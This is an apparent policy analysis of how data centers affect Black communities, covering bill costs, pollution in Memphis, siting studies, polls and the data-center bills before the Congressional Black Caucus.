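At least 30 days before leaving, the traveler sends the committee a request with the agenda, the invitation and a list of invitees. The traveler must explain how the trip relates to official duties and disclose whether they know of any lobbyists helping to plan it. If the traveler is an aide, the lawmaker who employs them must also sign, confirming that the trip would not appear to use public office for private gain.

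The traveler needs the committee's explicit approval before departure. A House member then files a report with the Clerk of the House within 15 days of returning. The report names whoever paid, describes the events attended and includes the earlier forms. A knowingly false statement can lead to prosecution.

Sponsors that employ lobbyists face tighter limits. The traveler has to justify a second night's lodging if such a sponsor pays for it. The Tunica conference ran from Thursday to Saturday, with departures on Sunday, so a member who stayed throughout would need three nights. Amazon and DTE both employ lobbyists, so they could not ordinarily pay for such a stay themselves. According to the form in the second filing, the institute planned and organized the conference and arranged transport from the airport.

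Cleaver's office sent his forms to the Clerk on 21 August 2025, less than two weeks after the conference ended and within the deadline. Ten minutes later, a Clerk's office employee replied that the trip agenda and the list of attendees were missing.

That afternoon, Cleaver's scheduler sent the conference program, which she said was what she had been able to get from the institute. Instead of providing an attendee list, she wrote that "all members of the Congressional Black Caucus were invited to attend." The public can therefore see who spoke on each panel, but not which other lawmakers attended or which company representatives were in the room.

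The second filing includes both the final program and an earlier agenda. The earlier agenda lists registration, policy panels, meals and the members' forum, but not the golf tournament, shooting contest, cigar lounge, concerts or pool party. House rules don't treat mainly recreational events as official business, so an organizer has a reason to leave them off an agenda meant for the Ethics Committee. There is no sign that a sponsor paid for Cleaver or anyone else to play golf.

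The disclosure system records trips and sponsors well enough, but it doesn't record conversations at a reception or on a golf course. For the question of access, that gap matters more than the missing list. If a utility executive spent an hour at Tunica persuading a caucus member to oppose limits on data centers, the travel forms would look the same as if they had never met.

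## What data centers bring to Black communities

Data centers can bring jobs and tax revenue, but they can also raise electricity bills and pollute the air. The benefits and harms often occur in different places. The biggest campuses, which are expected to bring the most jobs and tax revenue, are mostly in white rural areas, while many smaller data centers are in cities, often in Black, Hispanic or Asian neighborhoods.

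### Jobs and taxes in Richland Parish

The strongest evidence for the companies' case comes from Richland Parish in rural northeastern Louisiana, where Meta is building a $50 billion campus called Hyperion. *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (Gault, 2026, for the news site 404 Media) reports that community leaders expect 1,000 permanent jobs. Sales tax revenue has already risen by 2,000 percent, and local teachers have received a $50,000 bonus as a result.

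After a 2,000 percent rise, the parish now collects 21 times as much sales tax as before. Few other industries could do that for a place with about 20,000 residents. But the money has arrived during construction, when contractors buy materials and thousands of workers spend their wages nearby, and some of it will probably disappear when the building work ends. Many states also exempt data centers from certain taxes, so the price of a campus doesn't reliably indicate how much local governments will eventually collect. The Roosevelt Institute's *Empowering the South or Draining It* examines these exemptions across the South.

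The forecast of 1,000 permanent jobs works out to one for every $50 million spent. That many jobs would matter much more in Richland Parish than in a city the size of Memphis. USC Dornsife, introducing a set of reports on local campaigns over data centers, concludes that the buildings offer little long-term work once construction ends, though companies often promise large gains in employment. The Richland figures don't show how many of the jobs or building contracts go to Black residents.

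Economists have started to measure these effects across many places. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) cites a study in which Fernando Alvarez and three co-authors examined what happens to local jobs, businesses, house prices and electricity prices when a data center opens. They found a measurable increase in economic activity and a rise in local electricity prices.

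### Who pays for the grid

Hyperion needs far more power than the local grid can supply. In August 2025, Louisiana's Public Service Commission let Entergy build three gas-fired power plants to serve the campus. Entergy argued that Meta's payments would protect its other customers. Consumer advocates objected that Meta had signed a 15-year contract, while gas plants usually run for 30 years or more, so other customers could be left paying for plants they didn't need.

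A data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. A utility has large fixed costs for power plants, poles and wires, which regulators let it recover from its customers. A new data center adds to those costs, but it also buys a lot of electricity and so pays a share of them. Other customers gain if the data center pays the utility more than it adds to the utility's costs.

Imagine a utility that has fixed costs of $500 million and sells 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity each year. Each megawatt-hour has to cover $50 of fixed costs, so a household that uses 12 megawatt-hours a year pays $600 toward them. Then a data center opens and buys 2 million megawatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 230 megawatts.

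| What happens | Utility's yearly fixed costs | Household's yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $500 million | $600 |
| The grid has room, and upgrades cost only $20 million a year | $520 million | $520 |
| The utility needs new plants and lines costing $200 million a year, and everyone pays the same rate | $700 million | $700 |
| The utility builds the same plants and lines, but the data center pays the full $200 million | $700 million | $600 |
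| Everyone shares the $200 million, and then the data center closes | $700 million | $840 |

At the standard rate of $50 per megawatt-hour, the data center contributes $100 million a year. Household bills fall if it adds less than that to the utility's costs and rise if it adds more. A discount makes a rise more likely. At $30 per megawatt-hour, the data center would contribute only $60 million, and bills would rise if it added more than that to the utility's costs.

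The last row shows the situation that worried Entergy's critics in Louisiana. A long contract with a large exit fee reduces the risk, because the data center must keep paying or compensate the utility if it leaves early.

The example leaves out fuel costs and wholesale power prices. Where utilities buy electricity in a regional market, a very large new buyer can raise the price for everyone, even if it pays for all its own power lines. This may partly explain why Alvarez and his co-authors found higher prices near data centers.

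In February, the NAACP (2026) and 42 other organizations asked Wisconsin regulators to reject data center rates proposed by We Energies and related utilities. The coalition argued that households would face immediate increases while data centers got a discount. It was campaigning against the proposal, so its account gives only one side, but worrying about the discount is reasonable for the reason given above.

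Higher energy bills do more harm to people who already struggle to pay them. According to the NAACP, one in four Black families in Milwaukee spends at least 15.5 percent of its income on energy. These families have little room for even a small increase, and they would pay it whether or not they lived near a data center.

A researcher who studies electricity costs in Black communities made a similar complaint about Southern utilities, telling Canary Media that they behave like someone who orders "the fanciest stuff on the menu" because an employer is paying for dinner. In this comparison, customers are the employer. Utilities do have an incentive to spend more, because they earn a return on what they build, but regulators can refuse to approve a plant or make the data center pay for it.

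### Air pollution in Memphis

Data centers cause air pollution in three main ways. Power plants burn more fuel to supply them, the centers' diesel generators run during tests and outages, and some sites have their own gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center says fossil fuel plants emit sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, among other pollutants, and links these pollutants to heart and lung disease.

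Hernandez-Cortes and her co-authors estimate that an average data center opened between 2010 and 2023 causes $1.2 million a year in damage through local air pollution from power plants, compared with $4.9 million for one opening between 2024 and 2030. Nearly all the increase comes from the size of the buildings, since the newer ones draw about five times as much power. The $4.9 million figure depends partly on announced projects, some of which companies will never build.

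Those estimates don't show who breathes the pollution, because the power plant may be in another county or state. This is much clearer when the turbines are at the data center. The best-known example is in Memphis, across the state line from Thompson's Mississippi.

Musk's xAI opened a data center in southwest Memphis in 2024, near several mostly Black neighborhoods. It ran gas turbines there before it had an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. The county health department permitted 15 turbines in July 2025. A photograph with Gault's article shows turbines at the site on 31 July 2026. xAI has more projects under way in and around South Memphis.

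Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in work commissioned by Time magazine, found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 79 percent after the data center began operating. The Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* reports that figure, along with a warning that pollution is hard to trace to a single source in such an industrial area. A before-and-after comparison can also pick up changes in weather or in other factories' emissions, and peaks can rise sharply while the average barely moves. Still, turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, so some local increase would be expected.

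Mayor Paul Young has supported xAI's investment for the tax revenue, part of which the city planned to spend in nearby neighborhoods. The NAACP and many residents object that those neighborhoods already had too much pollution. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the money makes up for the health risk to residents, who had no say in taking on that risk.

Water use and noise vary more from site to site. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water but saves electricity, while sealed systems need little new water and often more power. A data center that draws on a town's only clean water source is a bigger problem than one that uses treated wastewater. Noise depends on the fans and generators and on how far away people live. In a July poll of 2,202 registered voters for ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, 74 percent were concerned about heavy water use and 73 percent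 about industrial noise. The pollsters named each problem and asked how worried people were, which tends to produce high numbers, and the answers don't measure actual water use or noise levels.

### Where companies build data centers

Majority-Black neighborhoods had 2.2 times the odds of hosting a data center compared with white neighborhoods in the same state, according to the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI*, published on 19 November 2026. The odds were 2.6 times as high for majority-Hispanic neighborhoods and 4.2 times as high for majority-Asian ones. Researchers at George Washington University and American University studied the locations of 5,291 data centers across about 81,000 census tracts, the small areas the Census Bureau uses to represent neighborhoods.

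Most neighborhoods have no data center, whatever their racial makeup. If 2 percent of white neighborhoods in a state had one, odds 2.2 times as high would mean that about 4.3 percent of majority-Black neighborhoods did. The study therefore supports the headline that Black neighborhoods are about twice as likely to host a data center, but it doesn't show that most data centers are in Black neighborhoods.

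The disparities remained after the researchers accounted for population, income, education, land costs and distance from major transmission lines. They also compared neighborhoods within the same state, so the disparities don't exist simply because Virginia and Georgia have many data centers and many Black residents.

Dhanaraj Thakur, who wrote the paper with Samantha Bradshaw, told Gault that he doubted developers were deliberately choosing communities of color. He and Bradshaw point to redlining, the practice of denying loans to Americans of color, which kept many of them in particular neighborhoods. Utilities often ran transmission lines through those neighborhoods, and developers now want to build data centers near the lines. This can explain only part of the disparity, because it persisted when the researchers accounted for transmission lines. Industrial zoning and fiber-optic connections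 may explain some of the rest.

NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* describes a study that also linked data centers to electricity, finding that local generating capacity was the best predictor of where they were. Closed coal plants also attracted data centers because the plants' grid connections remain. A neighborhood that had a coal plant for decades may get a data center solely because of those connections.

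Hernandez-Cortes and her co-authors seem at first to contradict the George Washington and American study. They conclude that data centers are not systematically in poorer or less white communities. But their own figures show a change over time:

| When the data center opens | White share of tracts with one | Median income of tracts with one | Rural share of tracts with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2023 | 50% | $95,216 | 8% |
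| 2024–2025 | 55% | $112,908 | 22% |
| 2026–2030 (planned) | 60% | $91,608 | 41% |

Tracts without a data center were 58 percent white, had a median income of about $85,700 and were 22 or 23 percent rural. Data centers that opened before 2024 were in noticeably less white tracts, as the other researchers found. Planned ones are in slightly whiter and much more rural tracts. For 2024 and 2025, the racial difference is small enough to be due to chance.

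The two teams also measured different things. Hernandez-Cortes and her co-authors looked at the share of white residents, not Black residents, and didn't adjust for income or land costs when comparing neighborhoods. In both studies, a small building full of rented servers can count the same as a vast campus. Most likely, existing data centers are disproportionately in neighborhoods of color, while the next very large ones are going to rural areas.

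Companies usually put landfills and most other unwanted facilities in poor neighborhoods, but neighborhoods with data centers have higher incomes than average. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* reports that areas within a mile of the data centers it examined had more people of color and dirtier air than the national median, but usually not more poverty. There are exceptions, such as the poor neighborhoods near xAI in Memphis.

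The move to the countryside won't necessarily spare Black communities, since the rural South has many of them. In Colleton County, South Carolina, developers have proposed nine data centers and two substations on land the size of 1,200 football fields. According to Canary Media's *After a white town rejected a data center*, the developers turned to Colleton after failing to build a similar campus in a mostly white county in Georgia. About 41 percent of Colleton's residents are Black or Latino, and 23 percent are poor. The order of events suggests how a successful protest in one place can move a project to another with less power to resist, though it doesn't prove that race affected the choice.

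### Secrecy in Bessemer and the effect of a hearing

A developer wants to build a $14 billion data center campus in Bessemer, Alabama, a majority-Black city in Sewell's district. Shaw reported that the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement during the planning and that residents have packed council meetings to oppose the project. The city council nevertheless approved rezoning for the project in November 2025.

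Supporters of a data center campus can point to jobs and new tax revenue, as in Richland Parish. Residents can't judge those promises properly if they don't know which company will use the buildings, how much power it will need or what the city has offered in return. Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, such as stopping landowners from raising prices, but those reasons mostly disappear once a developer has secured the land.

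The problem extends beyond Bessemer. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026), Ben Green describes secret contracts, heavy redactions and policymakers across the country signing nondisclosure agreements. In majority-Black Prince George's County, Maryland, which Ivey represents, the council set up a task force in April 2025 after a backlash against a data center campus that could draw up to 820 megawatts. The NAACP complained that several task force members had an economic or other interest in the project.

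Some residents learn about a data center only after officials have approved it. *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (ABC News, 2026), which Adam Mahoney reported for the newsroom Capital B, describes Zakiya Mabery's experience in Augusta, Georgia. In 2022, officials first authorized a $2 billion data center ten minutes' walk from her new house, without holding a public hearing. Two-thirds of the people who have since moved into her development are Black.

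The same story gives national figures from Zoned Out, a tool built by Harvard researchers. Communities that held a hearing before construction were nearly 80 percent white on average, while those without one were about 60 percent people of color. Communities blocked the data center 66 percent of the time when there was a hearing, and officials approved it 80 percent of the time when there wasn't.

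Hearings may well stop data centers, since a hearing sets a date, brings out information and gives opponents a reason to organize. But places with hearings differ from others in other ways, so the figures can't show how large the effect is, or whether Black communities would block far more data centers if they got the same chance.

Differences in community organization could produce the Zoned Out figures even if hearings had no effect. Suppose well-organized communities blocked 80 percent of projects and other communities blocked 10 percent. If four in five places with a hearing were well organized, places with hearings would block 66 percent of projects overall. If only one in seven places without a hearing were well organized, places without hearings would block 20 percent overall and approve the other 80 percent.

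Something like this could easily happen. Well-organized residents are more likely to demand a hearing, and they often have more money and better connections. Timing could matter too. Officials who approved projects in 2022, as in Augusta, acted before most people had heard of the issue. A developer seeking approval in 2026 faces a much more hostile public, with or without a hearing.

Zoning may also affect who gets a hearing. A developer who needs farmland rezoned usually has to go through a public process, but one who buys land already zoned for industry may not. Many Black neighborhoods border industrial land because of past planning decisions, so residents could lose their say without any official deciding to exclude them. A better test would compare projects that needed a hearing under local law with similar projects in the same state and year that didn't.

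The racial gap in who gets a hearing is a problem regardless of how that test turns out, because residents have an interest in being heard even when they lose. The same gap appeared in the November 2026 elections. According to ABC News, more than 40 jurisdictions held votes on data centers, and their residents were on average over 83 percent white and less than 5 percent Black.

### What Black Americans think

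The UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on 14 September, surveyed 1,000 people. It found that 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community and 11 percent supported one. Nearly half were strongly opposed. Shaw reports that 66 percent of Black respondents were opposed and 6 percent were in favor, the lowest support of any racial group.

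Black opposition was therefore about average, but support was notably low. About 28 percent of Black respondents took neither side, compared with about 24 percent of everyone. Black respondents were less opposed than Democrats as a whole, 76 percent of whom were opposed, even though most Black voters are Democrats. A caucus member could fairly conclude that Black constituents don't want a data center nearby, but not that they are more opposed to one than other Americans are.

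The September poll probably included few Black respondents. UMass Amherst's previous poll, the *August 2026 National Poll* (2026), matched its sample to the population by race, among other things. If the September poll did the same, about 120 of its 1,000 respondents were Black, and the 6 percent who supported a data center were about seven people. The margin of error would be around nine points for the opposition figure and four for the support figure. Black support is probably low, but its last-place ranking could be due to chance.

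Larger polls support the overall result. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and also found 65 percent opposed, with fewer than one in five in favor. Unfamiliarity with AI explains little of the opposition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 60 percent of heavy AI users opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of people who didn't use AI.

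*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that more people than in January saw data centers as bad for the environment and energy costs, though many remained unsure.

Cost could determine how many undecided people turn against a project. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a POLITICO poll in which support for a local data center halved when people imagined paying $10 more a month for energy. The household in the example above paid an extra $100 a year, or a little over $8 a month, when everyone shared the cost of new plants and lines.

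## The data center policies before the caucus

Caucus members have backed proposals ranging from a nationwide halt on construction to a federal study, and several have signed more than one. The table shows who was on record supporting each.

| Option | Proposal | Caucus members on record | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new construction | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sewell in favor | Introduced |
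| Order data centers to pay for power lines | Power for the People Act | Mfume, Ivey, Foushee, McClellan, Norton, Alsobrooks and Booker in favor | Introduced |
| Ask states to make data centers pay for the grid | Ratepayer Protection Act | Nearly everyone who voted was in favor | Passed the House; similar language is in the permitting bill |
| Study the effects on communities of color | Data Center Community Impact Act | Watson Coleman, Foushee, Lee and Norton in favor | Introduced |
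| Write a national plan for growth | Letter from New Democrats | Carter, Hayes and McClellan in favor | Requested in March |
| Speed up federal permits | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Jeffries, Waters, Booker and Warnock against | Passed both houses |

### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced their moratorium bill on 25 March 2026. It would stop companies from building or expanding AI data centers anywhere in the country. The halt would last until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The safeguards are meant to protect workers, consumers and the environment, according to Daly's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*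 (2026).

The best argument for a moratorium is that it would give companies a strong reason to help pass safeguards, because they couldn't resume building until Congress acted. At present, they can keep building if Congress does nothing. A pause would also give communities time before they take on costs that last for decades, such as those of the gas plants Entergy is building for Meta in Louisiana.

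The main objection to a moratorium in Congress is competition with China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag." How much a halt would help China depends on how long it lasted, and the bill sets no end date. Forty-one senators could hold up a safeguards law for years, or the president could veto it. But a later Congress could also lift the halt in exchange for very weak safeguards, since no Congress can bind the next one.

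A moratorium would help some Black communities much more than others. It could stop the nine data centers proposed for Colleton County, as well as a project like the one in Bessemer if construction had not begun. It would also keep other places from getting the kind of tax revenue Richland Parish has received. It would protect residents of southwest Memphis from an expansion, but xAI's existing turbines could keep running. A moratorium on new data centers would also leave much of the existing racial disparity in place.

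Shaw names one caucus member among the bill's co-sponsors, Sewell, but does not report her reasons for signing.

Color of Change, a racial justice group, is campaigning for the bill. Its petition, *No New Data Centers*, calls the spread of data centers into Black communities environmental racism and demands a halt until "guardrails can be put in place." It also notes that utilities asked regulators for more than $29 billion in rate increases in one year, double the year before. That figure overstates what data centers have cost customers because it counts requested rather than approved increases, and utilities also raise rates to repair storm damage and replace old equipment.

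The petition describes the places where companies are building data centers as mostly Black and economically disinvested. That fits Memphis, but not another of the petition's examples, Prince William County in Virginia, which is fairly wealthy and has no Black majority.

The proposal gained its most powerful supporter in the House on 24 June. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a moratorium at a session on much milder bills (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). He is not a caucus member.

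Jeffries did not endorse a data center moratorium. "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," he told reporters on 30 June. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, took this as a sign that he did not support the idea, and found little support for it among Pallone's other colleagues. But Jeffries's wording left him free to change his mind.

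Supporters tried again after the midterm elections, at a press conference that the advocacy group Food & Water Watch hosted outside the Capitol on 17 November. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine called for action, as did two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. None of the four is a member of the Black Caucus. McGovern's support matters because he is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor.

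### Making data centers pay for the grid

Far more lawmakers agree that data centers should cover the costs they impose on the electric grid. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, led the bill (Portuondo and Davidson, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, 2026). Both were in competitive races (Roll Call, *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*, 2026).

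The Ratepayer Protection Act would require each state to consider a federal standard under which large data centers pay for the upgrades they need, but a state could reject the standard. The bill is therefore weaker than Evans's statement to the House that these data centers "must cover the full costs" of the upgrades. Duyshart explains in *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*, an article for the National Association of Counties, that the bill covers only data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts.

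Many urban data centers are smaller than that. Emilia Sykes, a caucus member from Ohio, has complained about a cryptocurrency data center in Akron that can draw about 83 megawatts. A site of that size would fall below the threshold, even though it can use as much electricity as 63,000 homes.

Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" the states' existing move toward large-load tariffs, which are separate rates and contract terms for very big customers. The bill would therefore matter most in states that have not yet acted, and only if their regulators chose to follow the standard.

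Leaving the choice to states has some merit because state commissions already set retail electricity rates and know whether the local grid has spare capacity. But if a state's regulators side with the utility, the bill would lead to another proceeding without helping households there.

Kweisi Mfume, a caucus member from Baltimore, has proposed something stronger. He and Paul Tonko of New York introduced the Power for the People Act on 9 April, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland introduced the Senate version. Rep. Kweisi Mfume's office's *Reps. Mfume, Tonko Introduce Power for the People Act* (2026) lists four main provisions:

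- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, would write a rule making data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they require.
- Grid operators would have to put data centers in a separate queue for connection.
- Data centers would move up the queue if they brought their own new power and batteries, limited pollution and created well-paying jobs.
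- The bill would support better forecasts of how much electricity data centers will need.

The co-sponsors include Ivey, a director of the foundation, as well as Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Jennifer McClellan of Virginia and Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate from the District of Columbia. Two of the caucus's senators, Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey, back the Senate version. Consumer groups and official utility watchdogs from several states support it too.

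A federal rule would be harder for a utility or state to avoid than a standard that states may reject. Better forecasts would also help, because a utility that overestimates how many data centers will be built may build plants that its other customers end up paying for.

However, the transmission rule would cover power lines but not power plants, which are often a bigger expense. In the discussion of electricity bills, an imaginary utility needed $200 million a year in new plants and lines to serve a data center. A household's yearly share of fixed costs rose from $600 to $700 when everyone split the new costs. If $50 million of the $200 million were for lines, and the data center paid for those and then the standard rate for everything else, the household's share would be $650, so the rule would prevent only half of the increase.

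The queue has a different weakness. A data center that brings its own power strains the grid less, but that power could come from gas turbines beside a Black neighborhood, as in Memphis. The bill also rewards developers for limiting pollution, so much would depend on how grid operators weighed pollution against strain on the grid.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a White House pledge in March, along with other companies, to build or buy new power for their data centers and cover the cost of infrastructure upgrades. If the caucus asked only that data centers pay for the power and upgrades they need, it would be asking for what these four donors have already publicly promised. A law would still be worth having, because customers can't enforce a pledge.

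### Studies and advance notice

Bonnie Watson Coleman, a caucus member from New Jersey, introduced the *Data Center Community Impact Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 5 March. The bill would require the energy secretary to study how data centers affect communities of color and low-income communities. Its eight co-sponsors include three other caucus members, Foushee, Norton and Summer Lee of Pennsylvania.

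Outside researchers have already shown that data centers are more common in Black neighborhoods. They know much less about what happens to residents' bills and health after one is built, partly because companies and utilities keep many details private. A federal study would be most useful if the department obtained those details. It could also analyze small server buildings separately from giant campuses.

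A study by itself would not lower anyone's bill or stop a project, and construction would continue while officials did the research. The findings would also come from an administration that wants more data centers. Measures whose benefits are already clear, such as telling people about a project before officials approve it, should not wait for the study, even though supporters could reasonably argue that Congress needs evidence to write good rules.

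LaMonica McIver of New Jersey, another caucus member, has a bill on advance notice of data center sites, which addresses the complaints about secrecy in Augusta and Bessemer. Giving notice would be a small burden on developers once they had secured the land. But residents could use it only if they had a hearing to attend or a decision to challenge, and there might be neither in a neighborhood zoned for industry.

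### Building with conditions

Some caucus members want data centers in their districts if residents get some protection. In *Ranking Member Sykes Opening Statement at Hearing on Data Center Permitting*, Sykes (2026) said in February that she was "not reflexively opposed to data centers" and would support local governments that sought the jobs and tax revenue. She objected to the Trump administration's approach, which she described as rapid expansion with few safeguards, and asked for "strong guardrails" based on research. She did not define those guardrails in detail.

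The following month, 14 members of the New Democrat Coalition (2026), a group of centrist House Democrats, asked for a National Strategic Data Center Plan. Three of the signers, Carter, McClellan and Jahana Hayes of Connecticut, were also caucus members. Under their proposal, the Energy Department would forecast how much electricity data centers will need, examine the effects on the grid and customers' costs, and recommend where and how to build. It would also look for ways to save energy and water.

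The letter calls rapidly growing demand for data centers "vital for America's economy and competitiveness," so it assumes the country should build more of them. A plan could steer projects toward places with spare power, which would be cheaper than approving them one at a time and discovering later that the same region needs several new power plants.

The request has three limits. The signers wanted the instructions placed in a committee report that accompanies a spending bill. Agencies usually follow such reports, but the reports don't bind them legally the way a statute does. The department would have 18 months to finish, during which companies could start many more projects. The letter lists utilities, data center operators, consumer advocates and environmental groups to consult, but not civil rights groups or residents of the places chosen.

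Doris Matsui, a California Democrat outside the caucus, has a more detailed set of conditions. She told the Energy and Commerce Committee in July that the ratepayer bills were a good start but not enough (Matsui, 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). She wants data centers to use clean power, pay for water upgrades as well as electric ones, deal openly with local communities and invest in them.

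She also wants companies to spare forests and wetlands and build on brownfields, which are former industrial sites that may be contaminated. Reusing these sites saves open land and may bring a cleanup, but many Black neighborhoods border them. A rule that favored brownfields could put more data centers near people who already live beside heavy industry, unless it also limited turbines and diesel generators there.

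Conditions probably best suit members whose districts include both supporters and opponents of data centers, but they can be too vague to test. Almost any company could agree to "guardrails," and Meta could argue that its campus in Richland Parish already provides jobs and community benefits. Such a caucus position would mean much more if it named a pollution limit, a required payment or a deadline for public notice.

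### Faster permitting

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026, which campaigners call BAAJA, would speed up federal approval of pipelines, power plants, transmission lines, mines and other projects. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November, and the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December. President Trump had not yet signed it on 3 December, according to Sweeney (2026) in *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, but had indicated that he would.

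Much of the bill changes the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions before they act. More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker by a campaign group that opposes the bill, goes through the text section by section. The changes that matter most to people who live near a proposed project are these:

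- Fifteen kinds of federal action, including some work on gas pipelines, would never need an environmental review.
- Agencies would have two years to complete a full review and one year for a shorter one, and they could ignore research published after a review began.
- Opponents would have 150 days to sue. If a court found that an approval broke the environmental review law, it could only return the decision to the agency, and the approval would remain in effect in the meantime.
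- With a few exceptions, agencies could not revoke or reopen permits for projects that already had all their federal approvals.

The bill would also make large data centers pay certain transmission costs of connecting to the grid (Williams, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*). The original 417-page version incorporated the Ratepayer Protection Act, among other bills (Johnson, 2026, *Senators Revive Permit Reform 'Dirty Deal' with Trump White House*). Senators thus combined the most popular data center policy in Congress with a much more disputed one.

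Supporters of the Senate permitting bill argue that the country can't lower electricity prices if it takes years to approve a power line. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, promised more energy, more jobs and lower bills (Daly, 2026, *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals*). Clean energy advocates considered the changes crucial for moving away from fossil fuels, though some environmentalists were skeptical (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026, *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*). Unions, utilities and business groups also backed the bill.

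If supporters are right about prices, Black households would gain more than most because they spend a larger share of their income on energy. The administration, which supports the bill, projects savings of up to $366 a year for each American. New lines would cut prices less if data centers used most of the added power.

Democratic leaders in the House voted against the bill. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026), they accused it of gutting environmental review and undermining tribal sovereignty. They also complained that it didn't guarantee that the Trump administration would let low-carbon energy projects go ahead. Jeffries urged other Democrats to vote against the bill, which is the main one to speed up construction, but he has also declined to endorse a national halt.

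Williams, citing the Associated Press, reports that the NAACP also opposed the bill. This position fits the group's earlier campaigns over pollution in Memphis and electricity rates in Wisconsin. But opposing faster permits doesn't commit the NAACP to the national moratorium that Color of Change demands.

Environmental justice groups had opposed earlier attempts to ease federal review of data centers. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes the campaign against the Protect American AI Act, a House bill that would have exempted data centers from important environmental laws. In WE ACT's undated letter *Congress urged to reject fast tracking of harmful data centers*, campaigners warned that nearly half of US data centers were already in low-income communities, tribal communities or communities of color. That figure alone doesn't show a disparity, because close to half of all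 communities may fall into at least one of those groups, but the better-controlled siting study does show one.

The bill's effect on a typical data center would be mostly indirect. A company that builds on private land may need no federal environmental review, and the decisive vote in Bessemer was about local zoning. But the data center's gas pipeline or transmission line may need a federal permit. The new deadline would matter there, because residents who learn of a project late would have 150 days to find a lawyer and sue, instead of the usual limit of up to six years.

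### How caucus members voted

The House took two important votes on data center policy in late 2026. Only three members voted against the Ratepayer Protection Act, so nearly every caucus member who voted must have supported it. The Energy and Commerce Committee, where Carter serves, had approved the bill 52–0 in July. These votes were too lopsided to reveal a difference between members who sit on a board with company executives and members who don't.

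House Democrats voted 165 to 46 against BAAJA. News coverage gave totals by party but not for the caucus. If caucus members split as House Democrats did overall, about 12 of the 55 or so who can vote would have supported the bill. The real number could be much lower, since Jeffries and the NAACP opposed the bill, or higher, since unions and utilities supported it.

Defeating the bill would have required 37 of its supporters to vote no, for a result of 212–213. Forty-six Democrats voted for it, so the caucus could have defeated it alone only if at least 37 of those Democrats were caucus members, which is unlikely.

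Jeffries voted against the bill with the rest of the leadership. Maxine Waters of California issued a statement against it on 20 November, according to the tracker by More Than Just Parks. Two of the caucus's four senators, Booker and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, voted against it in the Senate.

Party totals don't show how Sewell, Thompson and the other five House members who help run the two nonprofits voted on BAAJA, but the House clerk's roll call does. Even with those votes, it is hard to infer a member's position on data centers. Voting no meant rejecting weaker environmental reviews, but also a requirement that data centers pay for certain transmission costs. Some members may have voted yes because they wanted that requirement, or new lines for wind and solar power, and cared little about helping technology companies.

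Senators replaced the text of an unrelated tax bill that the House had passed by voice vote in April, then sent it back to the House. Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, complained that the bill had never had a public hearing and that the House had no chance to consider amendments. Caucus members therefore could not vote to keep the data center charges but remove the limits on lawsuits.

### The January target and the new Congress

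The caucus does not appear to have announced a common position on data centers by the start of December 2026, about a month before its members' January target.

Costs look easiest for the caucus to agree on. Nearly all its members who voted on the Ratepayer Protection Act supported it, and several have already signed Mfume's stronger bill. Members should also agree fairly easily on advance notice, since even those who want a data center can support telling residents about it. A moratorium would be much harder to agree on, since Sewell has signed a bill to stop construction and Carter has signed a letter that treats more construction as vital to the economy. Both sit on the foundation's board.

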